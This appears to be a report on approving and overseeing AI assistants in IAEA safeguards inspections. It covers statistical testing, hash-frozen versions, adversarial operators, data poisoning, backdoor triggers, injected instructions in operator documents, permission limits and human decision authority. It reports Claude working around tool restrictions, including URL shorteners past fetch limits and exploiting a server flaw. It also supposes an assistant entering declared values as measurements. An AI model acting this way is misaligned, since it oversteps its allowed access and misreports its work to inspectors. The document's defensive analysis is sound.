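Even if an assistant does well in mock inspections, the IAEA must approve it before an inspector can take it into a plant. The IAEA would want to know how often the assistant makes mistakes on the items it will check there, which testers can estimate. It would also want to know how easily someone could cause a mistake on purpose. A low error rate on ordinary seals is weak evidence that this would be difficult.

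### How the IAEA approves equipment

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) mentions an established quality assurance procedure for authorising equipment and software for routine inspections. Evaluators consider whether the equipment is reliable and transportable and, most importantly, whether inspectors can use it in nuclear facilities.

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a paper from Sandia by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes the steps for authorising safeguards equipment as they stood in 2017. Prototypes undergo trials in working facilities, where operators can raise concerns. An independent team then carries out a vulnerability review, looking for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Member states run support programmes that help the IAEA develop equipment, and a different programme from the one building the device does the review. Before authorisation, the IAEA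 must verify that the instrument meets its users' requirements, assess its data security and expected reliability, and check the arrangements for manuals and training. The process can take several years.

The IAEA also tests systems at headquarters before installing them. Equipment that will run unattended typically has to work for 90 days without a failure, because it will usually run that long between inspectors' visits.

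This procedure works poorly for a trained model. Engineers who have tested a gamma-ray detector at 2% and 5% enrichment can be fairly sure how it will behave at 3%, because they know the physics. They have no such theory for a model that reads seal numbers. It may read clean numbers perfectly but fail on numbers with a little paint on them, and engineers can find that out only by testing it on painted seals.

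The other difficulty is that modifications made after a vulnerability review can introduce new risks. Haddal and colleagues therefore recommend another review after any modification. Companies now replace their language models every few months, so a model could be several generations old by the time the IAEA authorised it.

The IAEA could avoid this by approving the device and the model separately. The device, its security software and the limits on what the assistant may do would go through the full procedure once. A new model would then need only a standard set of tests and a shorter security review, as long as it gained no new permissions. For video models that inspectors train themselves, the IAEA could approve the training tool and an acceptance test that every new model has to pass.

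### What 300 clean trials show

If a tool makes errors at a rate p, its chance of getting n independent trials right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 trials without an error, testers can say at most, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that a reader would make fewer than one error a year on the 24,000 seals in Xinhua's figures would take about 72,000 error-free trials, or three years' worth of seals. Testing alone can't establish an error rate that low, so the inspector's own checks still matter after approval.

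The 3/n rule applies only when there are no errors. With one error the limit is about 4.7/n, so testers need 473 trials to support "below 1%", and with two errors they need 628. The longer tests are often worthwhile. A good tool with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 trials and failing. If the IAEA runs 473 trials and allows one error, the same tool has a 92% chance of passing, and a pass supports the same claim.

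Testers have to set the number of trials and the pass mark beforehand. A reader with a true error rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. But if a developer submits 20 versions with that same error rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

Testers also have to count missed damage and false alarms separately. A test on 300 seals may include only 30 damaged ones. Even if the tool spots all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, however well it does on the other 270. An inspectorate worried about diversion should care most about this miss rate.

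### Why one building isn't enough

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but readings of 300 seals in one store are not. The seals hang under the same lamps, on similar containers, and carry the same dust. If the reader gets the first ten right, it will probably get the rest right, so the later readings add much less information than the same number of independent trials would.

A reader might work perfectly in nine buildings out of ten but misread a quarter of the seals in the tenth, where the lighting causes glare. Its overall error rate would be 2.5%, so it should fail. The table shows its chance of completing 300 trials without an error when testers pick the buildings at random.

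| Where the 300 seals are | Chance that the faulty reader passes |
|---|---|
| All in one building | 90% |
| 30 in each of 10 buildings | 35% |
| 10 in each of 30 buildings | 5% |

Testing the assistant in more buildings is far more informative than having it read more seals in each. Even if it has no failures in ten buildings, it could still fail in up to 26% of all buildings, at 95% confidence. The IAEA probably can't arrange trials at 30 plants for every update, but it can collect pictures and recordings at many plants once and reuse them.

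The test set should be divided by type of facility and type of item, with a separate score for each combination, because an average over the whole set could hide a type that the assistant handles badly. Four types of seal would need 300 error-free trials each, or 1,200 in all, to support a claim that the error rate is below 1% for every type. If the set contains no 48X cylinders, the approval shouldn't cover them.

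The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of its 2025 workshop, recommends internal benchmarks for satellite images that reflect safeguards conditions. Similar benchmarks should work for seals, speech and accounting records. An expert quoted in a survey by Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, likewise said that users would need to benchmark language models for the mission instead of relying on default settings. The survey collected the views of 15 experts at four US national laboratories on nuclear security, the protection of material and plants from theft and sabotage. A plant's operator is normally an ally in that work, whereas in safeguards the operator is one of the parties under inspection.

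Another of the 15 experts had helped test commercial video-analysis products against simulated intrusions, and found that some features were easy to test but that comparing true and false alarm rates across products took a careful method. To measure these rates for a safeguards assistant, a test set would need staged anomalies, such as a seal on the wrong container, two swapped digits, or a cask where there should be none. Developers shouldn't see these items, or they may adjust the model until it passes.

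### Freezing a version and testing the next one

A test result applies only to the exact version tested. An assistant's version includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the surrounding software, the standing instructions in the prompt, the document index and any thresholds. For example, lowering the alert threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 changes the error rate even if everything else stays the same.

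Users can check that a device carries the approved version by using a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of numbers gives a completely different string. Haddal and colleagues recommend comparing hashes when the software arrives and again after installation. The user should get the correct hash separately from the software, for example by phone if the software was downloaded, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it. A matching hash shows that the file is the approved one, but not that the approved file is free of flaws.

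A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model without renaming it, so the IAEA could not freeze it in this way.

After an update, testers should run the old and new versions on the same items and look at where their results differ. For example, the old reader might make six errors on the 1,200 seals and the new one five. The total has improved, but if all five errors are on one type of seal that the old version always read correctly, the error rate for that type has risen from zero to 1.7%. Plants that use that type would be better off with the old version.

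A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Testers should therefore ask each question several times, count it as failed if any answer is wrong, and treat all runs of that question as one independent trial.

### When the inspected party controls the site

Safeguards equipment is used in somebody else's building, whereas most organisations install equipment in their own buildings and decide who can touch it. Haddal and colleagues point out that this makes use a potentially high-risk phase for safeguards equipment, when it would be relatively low-risk on the owner's premises. The operator controls the lights, the power supply and the position of every container, and its staff see the inspectors' devices year after year. The state controls customs and the telephone network. Equipment orders can also reveal who the customer is, because few other organisations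 buy such instruments.

Nearly all operators presumably have nothing to hide and want the inspection to go smoothly. Safeguards exist to detect the rare operator that is hiding something, and that operator would gain from an error by the assistant that an ordinary customer would want fixed.

The 3/n rule gives the error rate only for items like those in the test, so it doesn't measure the risk from an operator who chooses an item to deceive the tool. A tool that misreads one ordinary seal in 1,000 might misread a specially prepared seal every time. To estimate that risk, the vulnerability review needs people who try to deceive the tool and record how much time, access and knowledge they needed.

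An attacker may also have goals besides making inspectors miss a diversion. Haddal and colleagues list wasted inspection effort and embarrassment to the IAEA among the possible results of an attack. An operator who could trigger a false alarm every day might get inspectors to stop using the tool.

### Protecting inputs, training data, documents and notes

Blair and McCrory, also at Sandia, note that someone can alter safeguards information when an instrument generates it, or later while it is stored, transmitted or used in a calculation. They advise designers to build protection in from the start, because adding it later costs more and usually works less well.

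**Altered inputs.** An attacker could change a picture or spectrum on its way from the instrument to the assistant. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The instrument calculates a hash of each file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that instrument and has not been changed since. The signed data should include the time and a sequence number, or someone could present yesterday's genuine picture as today's. The key has to stay inside a sealed housing that shows if it has been opened, because anyone who extracts the key can sign forged files.

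*Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* requires authentication and time stamping of data, but a valid signature on a picture doesn't show whether the cylinder in it is real or a dummy. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists sensor spoofing among the concerns of US defence and intelligence leaders. Inspectors can protect themselves by measuring the same item in another way, because someone who fools a camera would also have to fool the scale and the gamma-ray detector.

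*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, 2022) explains that in data poisoning, someone manipulates the examples a model learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. This is a problem for safeguards because the inspected plant produces much of the data. A video model trained on a plant's own footage learns what is normal there from what the operator chose to do in front of the camera.

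The IAEA should train the assistant only on signed data from periods it has verified by other means, and keep a fixed copy of every training set. Some of the test footage should come from staged events that the operator had no part in. If a retrained model does worse on these events than the previous version did, someone should check what was added to the training set.

A records assistant reads documents supplied by operators and states, some of which could be false. Parada and colleagues include AI-generated fake information, such as manipulated satellite images, among the risks for safeguards. A document can also contain text that a language model treats as an instruction, for instance to leave a page out of its summary. Filters catch some of this text but can't be relied on to catch all of it.

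Every passage the assistant reads should carry a label showing who supplied it, and important figures should have a second source, such as the shipper's report for a cylinder that the receiver has declared. The assistant's access to the records should be read-only. It may still give a wrong answer after reading a false document, but it can't change the file, so anyone who opens the original will find it unchanged.

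An inspector's device may hold photographs, notes on suspicions and the list of selected items, all of which could be stolen. The simplest protection is to load only the files needed for one plant. Haddal and colleagues recommend encrypting the device, keeping strict custody of equipment at customs and in hotels, and switching it off during travel where possible. They also recommend disabling unneeded Bluetooth and GPS, preferably in the hardware, since software that turns a radio off can also turn it on again. The device should work offline inside the plant.

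While the device is offline in the field, IAEA staff in Vienna can't monitor it for faults or send an urgent fix. It is also still open to attack, because its software has to be installed and malicious code can get in through a memory stick as well as through a network cable.

A thief may want the model on an inspection device more than the notes, because a copy of the seal reader lets them try out altered seals in private until it accepts one. They can then use that seal at the next inspection. If a device goes missing, the IAEA should treat its model as known to an attacker and replace it.

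### Limiting what the assistant can do

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives a reason to restrict an assistant even when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic found that its model Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude had also used URL-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

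If an assistant filling in an inspection form can't open the spectrum for one cylinder, it might look for the enrichment elsewhere, find the declared value, and enter it as the measured value. The form would be complete and would show perfect agreement with the declaration, even though the assistant never read the spectrum.

Telling the model not to do this is worthwhile but isn't a control. The restriction has to sit outside the model, in accounts and hardware that it can't change. The workshop summary also calls for robust guardrails against unauthorised access, data manipulation and unintended behaviour by AI agents. For an assistant that inspectors carry into a plant, a sensible set of permissions might be:

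| Resource | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Records for this plant | Read |
| Spectra and pictures | Read a copy; the signed original stays in separate storage |
| Inspection report | Write a draft, which an inspector can copy into the report |
| Sample size and random selection | Run the approved code |
| Detectors and cameras | Nothing; an inspector starts each measurement |
| Network and email | Nothing |

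Because Claude exploited a flaw in one server's software, the strictest limits should be physical where possible. For example, a device without a working antenna can't send an email, whatever the model tries.

An assistant at headquarters needs access to more files to be useful, and a mistake could expose one state's secrets to people working on another. For each task, it should get a temporary account that can open only the files the analyst using it is allowed to see.

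### A provenance record for one cylinder

Provenance is the documented origin and handling of a record, measurement or model. A result's provenance record should let a colleague who wasn't there reconstruct how the inspectors got it. Links to source documents, like those in a records search, provide part of this record, but a measurement also depends on the instrument, its calibration and any changes people made.

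In an invented record for a cylinder declared at 4.50%, the assistant got one digit of the wall thickness wrong after the inspector read it aloud.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Cylinder 10473, type 30B; photograph of the data plate |
| Declaration | 4.50% enrichment, 1,540 kg of uranium; inventory list, revision 2, line 73 |
| Raw data | 300-second spectrum, signed by the detector at 10:42; ultrasonic gauge log |
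| Instrument | Cadmium zinc telluride detector, serial number 0312 |
| Calibration | Uranium oxide at 4.46% behind a steel plate, measured at 08:15 the same day |
| Analysis software | GEM, with its version number and hash |
| Assistant | Speech model and language model, each with its version number and hash |
| Prompt | "Enter the wall thickness and draft the measurement note"; full instructions and audio attached |
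| Assistant's output | Wall thickness 11.7 mm; GEM result 3.91% |
| Human edit | 10:51, inspector A: changed 11.7 mm to 12.7 mm after a second gauge reading; photograph attached |
| Final result | 4.41% ± 0.16%; inspector B checked the edit at 10:58 |

The edit to the thickness is the most important part of this record. The measured enrichment was about four standard deviations below the declared value with the first thickness, and is within one with the second. A record of only the final result would not show that a person had turned an alarming measurement into an ordinary one. The change was justified here, and a colleague in Vienna can confirm it from the photograph of the gauge.

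The colleague can also run GEM again on the stored spectrum and should get the same 4.41%. Running the language model again might give a different note, so the record has to include the original output as well as the prompt. Corrections should be added as new entries, with nothing overwritten, and the device should sign each one.

These records would also be useful after the inspection. If testers later discover that one version of a speech model confuses "eleven" and "twelve", the IAEA can search for every result that used that version and check the dictated wall thicknesses. Without the version number, the IAEA would have to suspect every measurement dictated since the model came into use.

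A complete record can still contain a wrong result. If the inspector photographed one cylinder's plate but held the detector against the cylinder next to it, every signature would be valid even though the measurement was recorded for the wrong cylinder.

### Trust in a model from one country

Inspecta and FatCat each come from a US government laboratory, and many leading language models come from American and Chinese companies. A state under inspection could reasonably ask whether the model's makers, or their government, had any influence over its output.

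An expert surveyed by Baweja and colleagues cautioned against models "trained by a potentially hostile country or organization" and suggested specific open-source alternatives. A US agency can apply that advice by listing the countries it considers hostile. This is harder for the IAEA because it works for all its member states, and they would disagree about which countries to list, with some including the United States.

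An inspectorate that relies on a company's servers also risks losing access to its assistant. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the US and would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. An inspectorate with staff from all over the world would have had no claim to an exception. The restrictions lasted only a couple of weeks, but verifying the inventory of a large plant can take that long.

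The IAEA could instead run its own models on its own computers. This would prevent sudden withdrawal and keep confidential records in the building, but the agency would need hardware and specialists when money is short. Small models for single tasks make this more affordable. The workshop summary favours them where they can do the job, partly because they are more transparent. If the IAEA trains a seal reader itself, it can document nearly everything that went into the model.

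For language models, open weights look like the most practical choice. The developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, so the IAEA can freeze a version, run it offline and let any state examine the same file. Published weights don't establish the model's origin, because developers often release them without the training data. Attackers can also download the model and practise on it without stealing a device.

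Joint testing could make a shared model easier to accept. Laboratories from states that distrust each other could each contribute test items, watch the trial and record the hash of the version that passed. The IAEA would have to keep some test items and all details of the failures secret, since a state that knew which seals the reader misreads could exploit those errors. Its existing rule on monitoring data similarly allows sharing with states only if this does not compromise the agency's ability to reach independent conclusions. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) listed both frameworks for jointly developing safeguards technology and the oversight of AI tools among the topics for its November meeting.

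A deliberate backdoor makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal one because the test set would almost certainly not contain the trigger. Haddal and colleagues suggest using several different systems to help detect this kind of interference. For seals, two models from developers in rival states could both read every picture, and an inspector could examine any seal on which they disagree. The two developers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger, but glare in a picture could still cause both models to misread the seal.

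## Deciding what only a person may conclude

When two models give different readings of a seal, one inspector first tries to explain the discrepancy. If nobody can explain it, it can lead to a letter to a government and, very rarely, to a debate in the UN Security Council. Different people take responsibility as the case proceeds, and the state has several chances to answer them. An assistant could help prepare the evidence at every stage, so the IAEA has to determine which decisions the assistant may make itself.

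### From one cylinder to the Board of Governors

Most of the rules come from safeguards agreements. The template for comprehensive agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

Suppose inspectors measure a cylinder with a declared enrichment of 4.5% and get 3.6%, and a second detector gives the same result. The IAEA's *Glossary* calls this a discrepancy, because the operator's records disagree with what the inspectors observed. The inspectors ask the operator about it on the spot. They may learn that someone typed the wrong cylinder number, which resolves the discrepancy.

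*Proliferation Alert!* (2015), a study by Harvard's Belfer Center of how the IAEA reports violations, describes in detail how an unresolved discrepancy is reported up the chain. The inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, who reports to a division director and to the head of the Department of Safeguards. The department can question the state, and INFCIRC/153 obliges the state to clarify its reports on request.

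A discrepancy becomes a possible anomaly if it might result from diversion or if it makes it harder for the IAEA to draw a conclusion about the state. Refused access and signs of tampering with a camera also count as possible anomalies. A possible anomaly is not an accusation against the state. The head of the department gives the Director General a list of discrepancies and anomalies every month. Most are minor and have causes such as broken equipment.

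A state evaluation group within the department recommends a conclusion about the state, and review committees then check its findings. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which can include places that inspectors don't normally see.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation in the plant | The inspector | Send an escort, show records, explain on the spot |
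| Discrepancy | The inspector and the section head | Correct its report; answer the written statement of results, which usually arrives within 60 days |
| Possible anomaly | The head of the Department of Safeguards | Give clarifications or extra access; dispute the need for a special inspection |
| Safeguards conclusion | The evaluation group recommends, committees review, the Director General reports | Ask the Board to consider how the IAEA is applying the agreement |
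| Report on a serious case | The Director General | Respond before the Board |
| Finding | The Board's 35 members | Offer reassurance before the Board acts |

A state that disagrees with the IAEA about what the agreement means can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. It loses that option once the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board can make that finding without proof of a diversion, and can then report the state to the Security Council. The state therefore has its best chance to correct a mistake early, while the question is still about one cylinder.

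The Director General can make such a report without accusing anyone. In September 1981, he told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He made clear that he wasn't reporting a breach. Both governments later agreed to additional safeguards, and effective verification resumed.

Automating steps on this path can be dangerous, even where the IAEA's thresholds make it look easy. The Belfer Center describes a case from 1993 in which North Korea's declaration differed from what inspectors found by 60 grams of nuclear material. That was below the 100 grams that then counted as a discrepancy, so software that applied the threshold would have closed the case. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought that the Director General should still hear about it, because he suspected there was more undeclared material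 and the country had been evasive. After considerable debate, the staff informed the Director General.

By 2015, the IAEA's staff had reported eight states to the Board for violating their agreements. The Board declared six of them non-compliant, but not Egypt or South Korea. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, still counted six cases in June 2022. Votes on these cases have become more divided over time. A fixed rule would treat friends and rivals alike, but the Belfer Center argues against making the process "machine-like and automatic", because the hard cases are ambiguous and no definition has ever settled them.

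### What the 2025 workshop ruled out

In January 2025, the IAEA brought 30 outside AI experts to Vienna for a workshop. The IAEA's summary of the workshop concludes that AI can't replace its inspectors and analysts "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The state evaluation group is responsible for recommending those conclusions.

Some of the summary's claims about AI describe January 2025 and are now dated. It states that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data", and lists self-correction as an emerging capability. Current models work through long problems in steps, run code to test their answers and often correct their own mistakes. The summary's warning that hallucination is a persistent property of language models is less dated, since some leading models still guess at more than half of the questions they can't answer.

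"Cannot recommend" can mean that a model isn't able to do the job or that it isn't allowed to. Better models weaken the first claim but not the second. Even if a model wrote excellent evaluations of states, no one could measure its error rate on that task.

The agreements also tie verification to people whom a state has accepted. The Director General appoints inspectors, the Board approves them, and a state can object to any inspector proposed for it or later ask for one to be withdrawn. The state has no such right over the software on an inspector's laptop, so if that software made the inspector's judgments, they would come from a source the state had no chance to refuse.

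The IAEA planned to use the workshop's results in internal policies and guidelines on AI, but it doesn't appear to have published any by early December 2026. The programme of its November symposium included the oversight of AI tools, but no results on this topic seem to be public yet.

Asked in July 2026 whether he would use AI in his post, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi answered "of course", but added that the final decision must stay with a human (RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026)). His answer leaves open how much software may shape the evidence before a person decides, which was the subject of a dispute over Iran.

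### The dispute over Mosaic

On 12 June 2025, the Board adopted a resolution on Iran's non-compliance by 19 votes to 3. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Robinson's *The IAEA and OPCW*, written from a critic's point of view, recounts that Iran accused the IAEA of coordinating and sharing data with Israel.

Several commentators blamed software. *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (Crooke, 2025) traced the main accusation against Iran to an algorithm from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. A website that republished the article called the conflict the first war "sparked by an AI program". A Ron Paul Institute article named Palantir's Mosaic platform and claimed that its data had shaped the IAEA's report of 31 May and flagged anomalies at two Iranian sites. According to the article, Mosaic infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as metadata and patterns of behaviour.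 The article also said that Iran had leaked documents that, according to Iran, showed Grossi passing Mosaic's output to Israel.

Grossi rejected the main claim at a UN meeting that October. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025) quotes him as dismissing the idea that the IAEA blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said AI helps to filter and order scientific publications, industrial indicators and other open information, but the IAEA's men and women inspect and draw the conclusions. The exact wording is uncertain because AI software wrote this summary of the meeting, and the page warns that it may contain mistakes.

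Part of the story is documented. MOSAIC is the IAEA's name for a programme to modernise its safeguards information technology. ScheerPost's *The IAEA's Mosaic Weapon* (2025) quotes a 2018 Bloomberg report that a Palantir tool was at the "analytical core" of this $50 million platform. The tool turned databases into maps of the links between people, places and material, and helped the IAEA examine about 400 million "digital objects". It also helped to "plan and justify unscheduled probes", according to ZNetwork's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran*. ScheerPost and ZNetwork are both highly critical of the IAEA, but the passages they quote are specific and plausible.

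The claim that the software produced the 2025 findings has much weaker support. One version, on the website Transcend, relies on a newsletter called DD Geopolitics for its account of Mosaic. No public document appears to show that any finding in the May report was based on the software's output. Evidence that the IAEA used a Palantir tool to organise information in 2018 doesn't show what it based a report on seven years later.

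Grossi's answer doesn't address the critics' reasonable point that software can influence a conclusion written entirely by people. *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (ScheerPost, 2025) reports that Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor, said the IAEA collected over a million pieces of open-source information a month. At 30 seconds each, reading a million items would take about 8,300 hours, or a month of full-time work for some 52 people. Analysts presumably see only what software ranks near the top. If the ranking favours suspicious items over innocent ones, it can tilt the analysts' conclusions.

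### Evidence that stands without the model

A useful test is whether the finding would still hold without the software's output. Suppose software flags a company's purchases as fitting an undeclared enrichment project, and flags a warehouse as a possible site. The IAEA asks for access, inspectors take samples, and a laboratory finds enriched uranium. The finding rests on the samples. The state can question how the inspectors took them, present its own analysis or explain where the uranium came from, all without knowing why the inspectors chose that warehouse.

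Suppose the software gives the warehouse a 93% probability of undeclared activity, and the IAEA reports that number to the Board. The state has nothing specific to answer. To challenge the number, it would need the model, its training data and the documents behind the score, some of which contain other states' secrets. Without these, it can only deny the charge, as a guilty state would also do.

This is why a state should be able to see evidence that supports a finding without relying on the model. The rule also protects the IAEA, which has good reason to keep its models secret but can do so fairly only if no finding depends on them. If critics again claim that an algorithm accused a country, the IAEA can point to the samples, photographs and ledger entries it has already shown the state.

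Intelligence from other governments is harder to fit into this rule, because the supplier may not let the IAEA show it to anyone. It can also be false, as with the fake documents, recalled by the Belfer Center, that purported to show Niger selling uranium concentrate to Iraq. People could examine those documents and recognise them as fakes, but a risk score calculated from them would have hidden them among thousands of other inputs. Material that the IAEA can't show to the state may justify a question or a request for access, but a finding against the state should rest on other evidence.

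A model also cannot fill a gap where inspectors have no access. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (nuclear-news, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). That is about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June (IAEA, *GOV/2025/65*, 2025). In September 2026, Grossi said that inspectors had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for over six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*).

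A model could use satellite images to estimate the probability that the stockpile hasn't moved, which might help the IAEA decide where to look first. But INFCIRC/153 requires verification to include the IAEA's own measurements and observations, and the model's estimate is neither. Until inspectors return, the IAEA can only tell the Board that it doesn't know whether the stockpile is still there.

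### How much to automate

Some people want a human decision at every step, so that a named person can explain each decision to the state and answer for it. The workshop summary comes close to this when it calls for human validation of AI outputs and human control of safeguards processes. But because of automation bias, that person may stop checking the outputs and simply sign them, and the signature would make it look as if someone had checked. With a million documents a month, people also can't make a decision on each one.

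A second view is that software should complete routine checks automatically while people audit samples of its work. The summary also tends toward this view, describing the automation of repetitive tasks as an opportunity for AI agents. The IAEA already uses a fixed rule to settle some small mismatches. Every three months it sends states a list of international shipments and receipts that it can't match with each other. According to the *Glossary*, the list leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, which is 16 g of plutonium or 150 g of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

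People chose that limit and can defend it, so nobody needs to approve each omission. But 500 omitted mismatches just below the limit would add up to one significant quantity, so software that applies such a rule should keep a running total for each state and alert someone when it grows.

Others worry more that the IAEA will be too cautious, because a diversion missed for lack of a good tool does as much damage as one hidden by a bad tool. INFCIRC/153 gives this view some support, since it obliges the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments" and to make every effort to be cost-effective. Iran's safeguards agreement, *INFCIRC/214*, contains the same duty. The Belfer Center also urges member states to give the IAEA the latest analytical tools.

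However, the IAEA can take account of a technology without adopting it. INFCIRC/153 lists what inspectors may do, such as examining records and making independent measurements, and the last item is using "other objective methods" that have been shown to be technically feasible. A state could argue that a model with no published test results isn't such a method, and take the dispute to arbitration. The people who most want the IAEA to use AI therefore have a strong interest in testing it thoroughly.

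The second view seems best for tasks with a right answer, if the audits are large enough to find errors. For judgments about a state, the first view is more convincing. Requiring a person is also much less of a burden there, because the IAEA draws one set of conclusions per state each year rather than thousands a day.

The oversight an assistant needs depends partly on whether it opens a question or closes one. If it wrongly opens an internal query about a cylinder, an analyst loses half an hour, but if it wrongly closes one, inspectors may never look at the cylinder again. An assistant should therefore be free to open internal queries, but a person should close them unless an audited rule applies. A person should also approve every question sent to a state, because even a polite letter can damage relations if it is based on a misread digit.

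### A possible division of tasks

The table applies these principles to the work of an inspection. It is a synthesis, not an IAEA rule.

| Task | What the assistant may do | Human check | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching shipments and receipts | Close exact matches and differences below a set limit | Set the limit; audit a random sample; review running totals | Version of the rule, mismatches, audit results |
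| Selecting items to measure | Propose strata; run the approved random selection | Approve the strata and the inputs | Inventory list, inputs, selection |
| Reading seals and taking notes | Propose a reading or an entry | Confirm it at the container; examine the seal | Photograph, original reading, correction |
| Measuring enrichment | Check the inputs; warn of a mismatch | Start the measurement; accept or repeat it | Spectrum, calibration, edits |
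| Reviewing camera footage | Rank events and set most of them aside | Review the flagged events; audit the rest | Model version, threshold, audit results |
| Resolving a discrepancy | Collect records; list possible explanations with sources | Decide whether an explanation is good enough | Evidence, reasons, names |
| Questioning a state | Draft and translate the letter | Check each fact against its source; approve and send the letter | Draft, final letter, reply |
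| Drawing a conclusion | Check figures and citations; argue against the draft | Evaluation group recommends; committees review | Evidence for and against, dissenting views |
| Reporting to the Board | Check figures and citations | Director General decides and signs | Final report and its sources |
| Finding a state in non-compliance | Nothing | Board members decide | Resolution and votes |

The row on resolving discrepancies would be the hardest to follow in practice. A tired inspector would be tempted to accept a fluent explanation for a low enrichment reading that comes with a link to a similar case from three years ago. The inspector should write down what evidence would show the explanation to be wrong, and then check for it. For example, if the assistant suggests that the operator mixed up two cylinders, the other cylinder should measure 4.5%.

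The Belfer Center reports that the IAEA has occasionally used a "red team" to double-check a conclusion. An assistant could do this for every state, every year, at little cost, by arguing against each draft conclusion. It would search the file for evidence the evaluation group had overlooked, including evidence in the state's favour, and the group would have to answer each point in writing.

The IAEA could go further and have a model write its own conclusion about each state, to be kept sealed until the evaluation group had finished. Comparing the two would show where the model and the experts disagree, though not which of them is right. The sealed conclusions would also create a political risk. If one leaked and it cleared a country the IAEA was about to report, that country could use it in its defence, and the IAEA would have to explain why it had a model write a conclusion it didn't intend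 to use.
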